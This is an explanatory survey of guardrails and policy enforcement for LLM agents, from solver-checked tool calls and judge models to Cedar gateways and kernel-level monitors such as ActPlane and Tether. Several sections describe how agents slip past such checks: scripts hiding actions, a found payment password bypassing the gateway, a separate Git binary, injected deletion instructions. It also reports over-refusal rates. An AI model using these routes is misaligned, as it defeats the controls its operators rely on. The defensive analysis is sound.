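With an open-weight model, Agent-C works in four steps:

1. The model writes the function's name and then its arguments, and a simple check confirms that each argument has the right type.
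2. When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the current data that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.
4. If they can, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the function's name and has the model try again, with a penalty on repeating the same call.

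Z3 therefore checks whole calls, and no token mask depends on its result. This avoids the mix-up between bookings that the mask caused. If the model writes a cancellation for H4T2KQ, the system discards the whole call, and the model can write a transfer to a human instead.

After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read. It also rejects a call if Z3 doesn't return an answer within its two-minute limit. Like other monitors that can only block actions, Agent-C can't enforce rules that require a later action, such as "close every file you open". If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C only marks the run as an error.

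Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Compliance, the share of runs that broke no rule, was 100% with Agent-C in every setting:

| Model and tasks | Compliance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
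| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

A task counts toward utility here only if the agent also followed the rules, which favours systems that enforce them. Even so, a simpler rule-based guardrail called AgentSpec had 79% compliance and 38.7% utility on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, and its utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's.

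The team also wrote 34 scenarios in which a customer pushes for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail runs without Agent-C, while no model did so in any run with it. When the customer in one airline scenario asked to cancel a stranger's reservation, DynaGuard, a neural guardrail, allowed the cancellation, but Agent-C blocked even the attempt to look up the reservation.

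Perfect compliance still depends on how the rules represent the conversation. The customer's "yes" reaches Z3 only because the model calls the function `action_confirmed`. In the retail rules, Z3 can verify that this call came first and named the same order, but not that the customer agreed.

With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task, 44% longer than the 333 seconds it took without a guardrail. Kamath and colleagues call the overhead modest, but for Qwen3-8B the time on retail tasks more than doubled, from 149 to 331 seconds. Some of the increase may come from conversations that got further before they ended.

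### Models behind a provider's interface

Deleting individual tokens requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose. For their models, Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it the same way, and sends the whole prompt again if it fails the check. All the Claude and GPT-5 results come from this version.

Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B both ways. Compliance stayed at 100%, but utility on retail tasks fell from 42.1% to 36.5%, and the average output per request to the model rose from 359 tokens to 600, of which Agent-C discarded 257. So Agent-C's guarantee comes from the check before the tool runs, and checking during decoding mainly saves tokens and failed attempts. A check before the tool runs can't replace slots and type-based masks, because they act directly on token probabilities.

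### Facts that expire before the call runs

Suppose reservation H9M3RW can be cancelled when the model writes its number, but the outbound flight takes off before the function runs, so the cancellation is no longer allowed. Decode-time grammars don't cover this case, because their guarantee applies only to facts that stay fixed once recorded. Agent-C fetches its data later, when the call is complete, but Kamath and colleagues assume no other process changes the data in the meantime. Check-in desks and other agents change an airline's database all the time, and could do so during Z3's check, which alone may take up to two minutes.

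The cancel function therefore has to recheck the flight's status in the same database transaction that cancels the booking, so that the status can't change between the check and the cancellation.

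## NeMo Guardrails and PL-Guard: fixed rules over a model's judgements

A policy engine can apply an explicit rule to something no database records, such as whether a reply gives medical advice, if a language model judges it first. An airline's booking check doesn't need this step because it can look up whether a flight has left. Suppose a passenger asks about flying after an operation and the agent answers "ten days is usually enough". No single word in that reply would trigger a keyword filter, but a language model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it advises on a medical condition. The engine takes the answer as a fact and concludes, for instance, that the airline must withhold the reply.

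The rule is still deterministic, but the facts it uses now come from a model that may misread the text or answer differently next time, and the rule cannot detect either problem.

### One message through NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the model. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses it to keep a banking agent from explaining check fraud or helping a customer bake a chocolate cake. Developers write rules as flows, which set out what should happen after a certain kind of message. To classify each message, the toolkit uses a language model to paraphrase it as a short standard phrase, called a canonical form, such as "ask to cancel booking".

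*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original design, in which the toolkit finds a message's canonical form, chooses the next step and produces the reply. Only the first stage always needs a model. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* traces two messages through these stages. "Hello!" took one model call and 0.48 seconds because the developer had written both a flow for greetings and the text of the reply. "What is the capital of France?" took three calls and 1.79 seconds because it matched no flow and had no prepared reply, so the model also had to choose the next step and write the answer.

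The current version surrounds this core with further checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* lists five stages: input, retrieval of documents, dialog, execution of tools, and output. Suppose the airline has written a flow for cancellations and switched on model-based checks of input and output. A customer writes, "Please cancel my trip, I've already flown out." With no documents to retrieve, the message takes this path:

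| Step | What happens | Model call |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | A model judges whether the message is an attempt to break the rules | yes |
| Canonical form | A model paraphrases it as "ask to cancel booking" | yes |
| Next step | The cancellation flow matches | no |
| Action | Code looks up the booking and finds a flown leg | no |
| Reply | Prepared text announces a transfer to a human | no |
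| Output check | A model judges whether the reply is acceptable | yes |

The airline's rule runs in steps that don't call a model, but only if the model has paraphrased the request correctly. If the model writes "ask about refund" and the airline has no flow for refunds, the code never looks up the booking, and the toolkit lets the model choose the next step. Rebedea and colleagues intended this, so that a travel agent with a flow for bus tickets could improvise one for flights. This makes the assistant more flexible, but it is the wrong default for a rule about cancellations, and the cancel function still needs its own check.

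The 2023 input and output checks each asked a model a yes/no question. The code for the output check searched the model's answer for the letters "no" and blocked the reply being checked if it found them, so an answer such as "Yes, nothing harmful here" would have blocked a harmless reply. In tests with gpt-3.5-turbo, the two checks together stopped close to 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% for the model alone. They also stopped 2% of helpful prompts. A similar yes/no check on whether a source text supported an answer was right 80% of the time.

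A more recent problem was that the toolkit counted some checks as passed when they could not be completed. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 stopped treating an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a pass. It also fixed a service that silently reported a pass when the requested checks could not run on the message. Each check must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or change the text. An airline that uses such a toolkit should test what happens when the checking model is down as well as when it answers.

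### PL-Guard: rules over probabilities

A yes/no answer hides how close the decision was. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the model's uncertainty and carry it through the rules. (Kang and Li (2025), in *R²-Guard*, had already combined safety classifiers with logical rules in this way.)

PL-Guard starts with a draft reply from the base model. It then puts a series of true/false questions to a model about the user's request and the draft. Each question stands for a predicate, a statement that either holds or doesn't, such as "the request asks for help with hacking". PL-Guard doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probabilities $q_T$ and $q_F$ that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token, and rescales them:

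$$\hat{p} = \frac{q_T}{q_T + q_F}.$$

If the model gives "True" 45% and "False" 5%, the predicate gets a probability of 0.9.

These values go into rules in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. One rule, slightly abbreviated, is

`unsafe_cyber_steps :- prompt_cyber_abuse, response_steps`

which means that the draft is unsafe if the request asks for help with a cyberattack and the draft supplies the steps. If the two predicates have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, ProbLog multiplies them and gets 0.72. Multiplying is correct only if the two facts are independent. Otherwise the chance that both hold could be anything from 0.7 to 0.8.

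If any rule about unsafe replies exceeds 0.5, PL-Guard recommends a refusal or a rewrite. If none does but a rule about needless refusal exceeds 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. Otherwise, it recommends keeping the draft. The base model then writes the final reply with this recommendation in its prompt, but Chatterji and colleagues note that the model may not follow it.

PL-Guard uses the highest probability for any single rule rather than the probability that at least one rule applies, because low probabilities would otherwise add up. Eight independent rules at 10% each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, which would lead to a draft being rejected even though each rule alone is unlikely to apply.

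### Near the threshold

Far from 0.5, errors in the scores hardly matter. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, either could be off by a tenth and the draft would still count as unsafe. Near the threshold, tiny errors decide the verdict:

| Request asks for an attack | Draft gives steps | Product | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | refuse or rewrite |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.504 | refuse or rewrite |
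| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | no objection |

Each score differs by one percentage point between the last two rows, and in the last row the model still rates each fact as more likely true than false. The independence assumption can also reverse the verdict. If the draft contains steps exactly when the request asks for them, then at 0.70 and 0.70 both facts hold together 70% of the time, far above the threshold. In practice, requests and drafts are surely related, since the draft answers the request. The scores are also uncalibrated, so a predicate with a score of 0.9 need not hold in nine cases out of ten.

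In one published trace, the base model had refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. PL-Guard's questions gave scores of 0.867 for "the reply refuses" and 0.621 for "the context is benign", and their product, about 0.54, was just high enough to recommend a helpful answer. If the context score had been 0.57, the product would have been 0.49 and the refusal would have stayed in place.

In another trace, a user asked how to obtain someone else's official record. The model put the probability of a harmful request at 0.060 and of a harmful draft at 0.107. ProbLog multiplied these to 0.006, and PL-Guard kept the draft. The arithmetic was correct, but no question had asked whether the user was entitled to see the record. (The draft only pointed to the responsible government office, so the benchmark's label "unsafe" is debatable.)

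That benchmark, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that a system refuses or needlessly limits, and unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that it answers with usable harmful guidance. All four systems used the same Phi-3 model with 14 billion parameters, and a separate Qwen model graded the replies:

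| Method | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 14.8 |
| Model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30.4 |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers and refused or limited 23 more safe ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an unsafe answer is. It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from the logic, because Chatterji and colleagues leave threshold tuning to later work, and a judge with stricter instructions might have produced similar results. The structure of the rules did affect the results. With 4 predicates instead of 16, unsafe compliance was 2.0% and over-refusal 16.4%. Going up to 24 brought no further gain.

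### Contracts and a logic solver

Researchers at Fujitsu use the same division of labour for contracts. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, check non-disclosure agreements against a company's list of preferred terms. One of their rules finds a definition of confidential information too broad if any of these holds:

- It covers written information without requiring a confidentiality marking.
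- It covers oral information without requiring written confirmation.
- It waives marking altogether.

Each condition breaks down into true/false questions about the contract's text. GPT-4.1 answers them, and Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses, evaluates the formula. Malik and colleagues tested 95 guidelines on five real contracts, which makes 475 decisions, and compared the results with the legal team's. In the table, precision is the share of reported breaches that were real, and recall is the share of real breaches that the system reported. Both are averages over the five contracts:

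| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the policy in the prompt | 75.8% | 31% | 68% | 69.1% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 68% | 81% | 92.1% |

Accuracy makes both methods look better than they are, since a program that declared every clause compliant would reach 86.5%. Precision and recall are more informative. PolicyGuard missed about one breach in five, and about one in three of its reports was a false alarm. These error rates are acceptable for a first pass that a lawyer reviews, but not for automatic approval.

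Its verdicts were also stable, with 97.0% identical in all ten runs. Only 92.1% were right in all ten, so about 5% of the decisions, or 23 of the 475, were wrong in the same way every time. Repeating the check and taking a majority vote would not find these errors.

Part of the improvement came from rewriting the guidelines, before any logic was involved. Malik and colleagues had a model turn each guideline into an explicit condition that covered its intended effect as well as its original wording. Adding these conditions to a plain prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. Splitting them into separate questions and leaving the verdict to Z3 added another nine points. This second step also did the most to stabilise the results. Accuracy with the plain prompt and explicit conditions still fell five points between one run and ten, compared with 1.3 points for the full system.

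### Errors in translation

Most errors in these systems come from translating language into logic, and few come from the solver. The translation happens at two points. Before the system goes live, someone, usually with a model's help, turns the written policy into rules. Once it is running, a model or a pattern matcher turns each new text into facts.

Mistakes in the rules can be common. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. Their compiler had to repair or reject 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones because of structural defects. Malik and colleagues test each rule on a passage that breaks it and repair the rule if it fails to fire. This test catches rules that are too narrow but not ones that are too broad, which may be one reason their system raises so many false alarms.

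*PolicyLLM* goes further in checking the rules themselves. It describes a system that turns a written policy into decision graphs, validates them with the Z3 solver, and then enforces them on a model's output. A solver can detect branches that contradict each other or that no case can reach, but it can't confirm that the graph matches what the compliance team meant. On a policy-compliance benchmark, the system had the highest recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods, but it still missed more than a quarter of what it should have found. On a separate benchmark, it produced no ungrounded claims, while the neural and retrieval baselines scored between 0.20 and 0.55. The paper warns against treating this result as a guarantee for real deployments.

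The compiler in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates counterexamples where the rules and the policy disagree, then revises the program in response. The program uses small models for narrow questions of meaning and ordinary code for whatever code can extract. Across a set of real policy tasks, *SCOPE* had a higher average accuracy than the prompt-based and workflow-based methods tested against it.

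Errors in turning text into facts are easiest to see in a system that measures them by type. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes such a system, which drafts damage reports on medical devices. Formal logic checks only the input. For example, before the model may describe the damage, the form must contain either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. The logic tests each alternative as a separate branch and blocks generation if both fail. In 100 tests, it found every missing requirement.

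No solver checks the finished report. The system compares it with the source material by pattern matching and by similarity of meaning, and the detection rates are lower:

| Content | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | text patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

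Comparing two serial numbers is exact. That the check still missed 17% of the invented values suggests that the difficulty lies in finding them in the text, and Sigloch and Benzmüller do say that the results depend on how well the patterns cover the domain. For whole statements the comparison itself is uncertain, because a plausible invention can be closer to the source in wording than an honest paraphrase. The expert who tested the system finished reports 30% faster overall, but spent twice as long on the final review. (This comes from six reports by one person.)

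### Google's judge model

Google's semantic governance policies, available in preview in November 2026, use a judge model instead of logic to enforce a company's rules. The company writes the rules in plain language, and the model decides whether each tool call that an agent proposes complies with them. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a second test, on by default, in which the judge compares the call with the user's request. A call runs only if it passes both tests; otherwise, the agent receives a denial message.

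Google's example is a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule lets the agent send unreleased quarterly results only to example.com addresses until the company publishes them, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

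This approach avoids the errors described above because nobody has to translate the policy into rules. A compliance officer can write a new rule in a minute, but the company can no longer rely on the same input always getting the same verdict. Google warns that verdicts may vary, and recommends testing the approach without enforcement first and using other controls alongside it.

Much of the example rule needs no judgement. Code can compare a recipient's domain with example.com and today's date with the release date, and get both right every time. Only "contains unreleased quarterly results" needs a model. In a hybrid, a persuasive story about an investor's urgent request could influence the model's answer to that question, but it couldn't create an exception for the investor's address. Google's judge, by contrast, applies the whole rule to a conversation that may contain the story. It also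 can't query a database. Google advises companies to put facts such as the release date into the agent's instructions, where they can go out of date.

The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece as the model generates them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* therefore requires the agent to call its model without streaming, so complete mediation depends on a setting in the agent's own configuration.

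### The time a model adds

Querying a model takes far longer than applying a rule. In Sigloch and Benzmüller's system, checking the input logically took less than 20 milliseconds, while comparing a finished chapter took 16.6 seconds. Rebedea and colleagues put the latency and cost of their three stages at about three times those of a normal reply. PL-Guard took two and a half times as long as the base model alone, although that includes generating the reply a second time.

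For agents, the most direct comparison comes from Yu and colleagues. They reimplemented a verifier in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every call that would change data. It is also called PolicyGuard but is unrelated to Fujitsu's. With this verifier, the average simulation on airline tasks took 74% longer, although it made only 347 model calls in 250 simulations, or about 1.4 per conversation. Yu and colleagues' own rule-based check needed no model calls and decided in microseconds. The 74% figure is best taken as a rough guide, because they measured their own version of a rival design. Some of the extra time may also come from conversations that ran longer after a denial.

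Engineers can reduce the delay. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes an option in NeMo Guardrails to predict the canonical form, the next step and the reply in a single model call. Since version 0.22, input checks can also run while the main model writes its reply. If the checks take half a second and the reply two seconds, the user waits two seconds instead of two and a half. A check on a tool call can't start early because it needs the finished arguments, and the tool can't run until the check finishes.

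## Cedar, ActPlane and Tether: checks at the gateway and in the operating system

A check that only compares a tool call's arguments with fixed values hardly delays the call. *OpenKedge* (2026), a design for controlling the changes that agents make to shared systems, reports that its rules take less than a millisecond to evaluate. It uses Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, created Cedar and also built its own product on it, AgentCore Policy, which checks the tool calls of companies' agents. AWS opened a preview in December 2025 and announced the full release the following March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

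AgentCore puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway is a server that receives each tool call and forwards it only if the policy allows it. Neither the model nor the agent's code takes part in the decision.

### A refund rule and three requests

*AutoCedar* (2026) defines the four things a Cedar rule can refer to. The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context is information about the circumstances of the request. In AgentCore, the principal is the logged-in user, the action is a tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context includes the arguments of the call.

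AWS gives a rule for refunds in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*. In simplified notation it reads:

`permit (principal, action == refund, resource) when { principal.role == "refund-agent" && context.input.amount < 200 }`

A policy can also contain `forbid` rules. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches it. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one `permit` rule matches and denies it if none does. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and a `permit` rule can never override a `forbid` rule.

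Suppose that a user with the right role asks the agent for refunds, and that the policy contains only the rule above:

| Request | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | `permit` | allow |
| $300 | none | deny |
| $150, then another $150 on the same order | `permit`, both times | allow both |

Cedar correctly allows each refund because each one is below the limit. It keeps no record of earlier requests, so the third customer receives the $300 that the second could not get.

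The role comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the amount. This is harmless here because the tool pays out the same amount that the engine checked. Relying on the model is riskier in an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, where a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The rule takes the order date from the call's arguments, so if the model supplies the wrong date, an old order can be refunded unless the refund tool checks the date itself.

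The airline's cancellation rule has the same problem, because a call to cancel carries a booking number and a Cedar rule in AgentCore can't look up whether the customer has flown the outbound leg. Cedar itself would accept that fact if another program supplied it. *OpenKedge* supplies such facts by adding the current state of the system to the context before each evaluation.

### Analysis before the first request

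Cedar has no loops and no stored state. Each condition is a finite combination of comparisons, so evaluation always ends, and in common cases it takes time proportional to the size of the input. These restrictions also let a program translate a rule into a logical formula and answer questions about every possible request without evaluating any of them.

AWS describes several mistakes that such an analysis finds. One rule requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, so it can never allow anything. Another allows a discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is always true. Finding a third mistake requires comparing two rules. One permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but the other forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so the first has no effect.

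The analysis can also compare an old policy with a new one. Suppose a rule permits bulk discounts on 50 or more items unless they are limited editions, and an editor changes the exception to "limited editions, and more than 200 items". The extra condition narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the edit looks stricter. AWS's tool reports that the new policy is more permissive.

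The gateway uses a related technique when the agent requests the list of tools, before it makes any call. The gateway works out which tools the policy would deny whatever the arguments, and leaves them off the list.

Administrators can write rules in plain English, such as one that lets users with a certain permission transfer less than $10,000. A language model drafts the Cedar code. A program then checks that the code refers only to tools and arguments that exist, and the analysis looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have conditions that can never be met. Any errors go back for correction.

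None of these checks would find a wrong limit. In one example in AWS's documentation, the written requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar code beneath it requires an amount below 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

### Running totals and model scores

AWS addressed the split refund in August 2026 with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. A Dogwood rule could forbid a refund if the refunds requested in the session add up to $200 or more. The total includes the current request, so the rule would allow the first $150 refund but block the second, which would bring the total to $300.

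Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a case in which an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when they arrive, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

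The limit also applies only within one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a new session starts a new count. The customer from the third row could therefore still collect $300 over two conversations. To enforce a limit per order, the refund system itself has to keep the total. (AWS also restricts these rules to a window of 24 hours and three history conditions each.)

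Another drawback of Dogwood's history conditions is that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on them, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company that uses these conditions to check requests against earlier ones therefore loses the ability to prove what its rules allow.

Since June 2026, rules have also been able to use the output of trained models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data at the gateway. A model gives the text a score from 0 to 1, and a rule compares the score with a threshold. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) sent the same violent threat in Japanese four times, and the gateway blocked it three times, probably because the score varied around the threshold of 0.2. In another of Jinno's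 tests, the gateway could not evaluate a guardrail rule and denied even harmless requests.

### Actions that never reach the gateway

A gateway provides complete mediation only for actions that pass through it. Coding agents can usually run any program on the machine through a shell. If an agent writes a script called `release.sh` and runs it, a check on the tool call receives only the script's name, not the programs it starts. Reading the script first would help in simple cases, but a program's behaviour can depend on files and network replies that don't exist until it runs.

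In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. Of these rules, 45% concerned actions that the operating system can observe, such as starting a program, deleting a file or opening a connection. About a third of the rules in this group depended on the order of events or on where data came from. Another 38% of all the rules depended on the contents of files, and only 17% were purely about reasoning, communication or style.

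Their system, ActPlane, enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out these actions on behalf of every program. One rule, for a project in the Go language, blocks a commit, the step that records a change to the code, until the tests have passed. Slightly simplified, it reads:

`kill "git commit" by AGENT unless "go test" succeeded since last edit of *.go`

A compiler turns the rule into a compact table and loads it into the kernel through eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small programs there. At each relevant event, the kernel program consults the table and updates its record of what has happened:

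| Event | Tests passed since last edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits `server.go` | no | |
| `go test` ends with an error | no | |
| The agent runs `git commit` | no | the kernel ends the process |
| The agent corrects the file | no | |
| `go test` ends successfully | yes | |
| The agent runs `git commit` | yes | the commit goes ahead |
| The agent edits the file again | no | |
| A script runs `git commit` | no | the kernel ends the process |

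The last row works because ActPlane attaches a set of labels to each process, file and network address. It stores each set as the bits of one number. Suppose the right bit means "started by the agent" and the left bit means "has read the password file". A script that the agent starts carries 01. When the script reads the password file, which carries 10, the kernel combines the two numbers and the script now carries 11. A rule that forbids any process with the left bit set from opening network connections then applies, however many programs the data has passed through.

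`kill` ends a process just after the forbidden operation, which here is the start of `git commit`. A rule can instead use `block`, which stops an operation before it takes effect, or `notify`, which only sends the agent a message. The agent also receives a reason for each denial, such as a reminder to run the tests first.

The rule matches commands, so its guarantees are limited. A successful test of one small part of the project would presumably satisfy it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also evade it by using its own Git program, although the kernel would still register that program's file and network operations.

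Of the rules that concern files or system actions, 74% depend on details of the particular project, such as the fact that its tests run with `go test`. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write rules itself. Rules that an operator loads before the agent starts take precedence, and the agent can add restrictions to them but can't remove any. Only the operator's rules provide security, because an agent under an attacker's control could leave out its own.

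### How much ActPlane catches

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from the projects on 190 recorded runs. In 114 of them the agent broke a rule, either directly, through a script, or through a harmless-looking command that hid the action. The other 76 runs complied. The comparison included a language model that judged each tool call, fixed patterns for tool calls, and FIDES, which tracks data flow between tools:

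| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for the three checks on tool calls. Those three checks corrected almost nothing on hidden actions. After one revision of its rules, ActPlane's detection rate rose to 94.7%, but this is a best case because the revision used evidence from the same runs that ActPlane had missed.

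Without the explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but the agent complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% with them. The last column suggests that the explanations also had a drawback. Most wrongful stops came from rules that were too broad, and a confident explanation of a mistaken denial may have diverted agents that would otherwise have finished the task.

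With 32 rules loaded, a replay of an agent's work took 1.9% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, took 6.5% longer. The highest figure was 8.4%, with 100 rules. No rule fired in these tests, so they measure only the time added by monitoring. With 100 rules, the time to open a file rose from 0.6 to 13.4 microseconds, but an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model to respond.

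On 21 coding tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, chosen because they involved rules the kernel could enforce, ActPlane also raised scores for fulfilling the user's request by 9.9 points and scores for implementation and testing by 9.7. On 361 tasks that tempt an office assistant into harmful actions, it reduced unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had already handled safely. The 28 failures included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside a separate service, such as a database. The kernel can write a file without any indication of whether its contents are harmful.

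### Tether: run first, commit later

ActPlane lets a command run on the real system and intervenes when it breaks a rule. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a system from Google DeepMind, run each command on a disposable layer over the file system and keep the results only if they comply with the policy. Tether works in four steps:

1. It starts the command in the sandbox and records its system calls. A local proxy holds back outgoing network requests.
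2. From these records it infers actions of 11 kinds, such as read, copy and upload.
3. A policy engine checks the actions against the rules and updates the labels on files.
4. If the engine allows them all, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

In the paper's example, a company wants to keep `servers.csv`, its inventory, off an outside website, but lets the agent send status reports there. The agent uploads `report.txt`, overwrites it with a copy of the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, because overwriting `report.txt` changed its label from Public to Sensitive.

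The labels form an order, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Write $\sigma(f)$ for the label of file $f$, $T$ for the label of everything the model has read, and $a \sqcup b$ for the stricter of two labels. Leaving aside labels on folders, three of the update rules are:

$$\text{read } f:\ T' = T \sqcup \sigma(f)$$
$$\text{write } f:\ \sigma'(f) = \sigma(f) \sqcup T$$
$$\text{copy } f \text{ to } g:\ \sigma'(g) = \sigma(f)$$

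Copying the inventory leaves $T$ unchanged because the data never enters the model's text. If the agent prints the inventory on the screen instead, $T$ becomes Sensitive. The fuller version of the upload rule then stops the agent from uploading any file to the outside site, even a public one, because the model might have put some of the inventory into that file.

System calls don't show exactly which bytes went where. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow between them. This is cautious but causes false alarms. For example, a search through the whole disk opens secret files even if none of their contents appear in the result.

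Tether's engine and rules are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that Secret data never leaves the local machine. A language model helps write such proofs, but Lean rejects any faulty step. Each proof covers action sequences of any length, so Tether, unlike Dogwood, combines memory with formal analysis.

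These proofs take the inferred actions as given, so if Tether misreads a system call, the engine applies the policy correctly to the wrong facts. Sistla and colleagues looked for such errors by generating random chains of file operations and by having a model attack the system. The attacks exposed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the attack success rate on ten tasks fell from 40% to 0%.

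They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison they used Auto Mode, the model-based monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without Tether's policy in its instructions:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

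Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose effects don't show in the command. Most of Tether's lead comes from the system administration benchmark. On LinuxArena, the other benchmark, Auto Mode with the policy caught 143 of 145 attacks. It blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can model every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. Tether can block both, but that also stops legitimate database work. In another 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, whether an action was harmful depended on its meaning, as with a malicious change to a file the agent was allowed to edit. No data-flow rule can catch these cases. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so Tether might raise more false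 alarms on a new project.

Tether's tracing tool slowed the experiments noticeably, though the evaluation doesn't report by how much. A faster tracer in the kernel could replace it. A harder problem is that the proxy releases a network request as soon as everything up to that point complies with the rules. If the same command breaks a rule later, Tether can discard the changed files but can't recall the request.

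### Choosing between the gateway and the kernel

The same action can be easy to judge at one boundary and unreadable at the other:

| Action | Information at the gateway | Information in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A $300 refund through the refund tool | user's role, tool, amount | a process and an encrypted connection |
| A script that commits untested code | at most the command that starts the script | each program, edit and test result |
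| A script that copies and uploads a customer file | at most the command that starts the script | the read, the write and the connection |

A limit on refunds therefore belongs at the gateway, while a rule about tests or files belongs in the kernel, as long as the agent's programs run on a machine the company controls. If a tool runs on another firm's server, the local kernel handles only the connection to it.

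The kernel can still help enforce the refund limit without interpreting a refund. If the agent has a shell and finds a password for the payment service, it could run a script that sends a refund directly to that service, bypassing the gateway. A kernel rule that lets the agent's processes connect only to the gateway blocks this, so the Cedar rule applies to every refund the agent can make.

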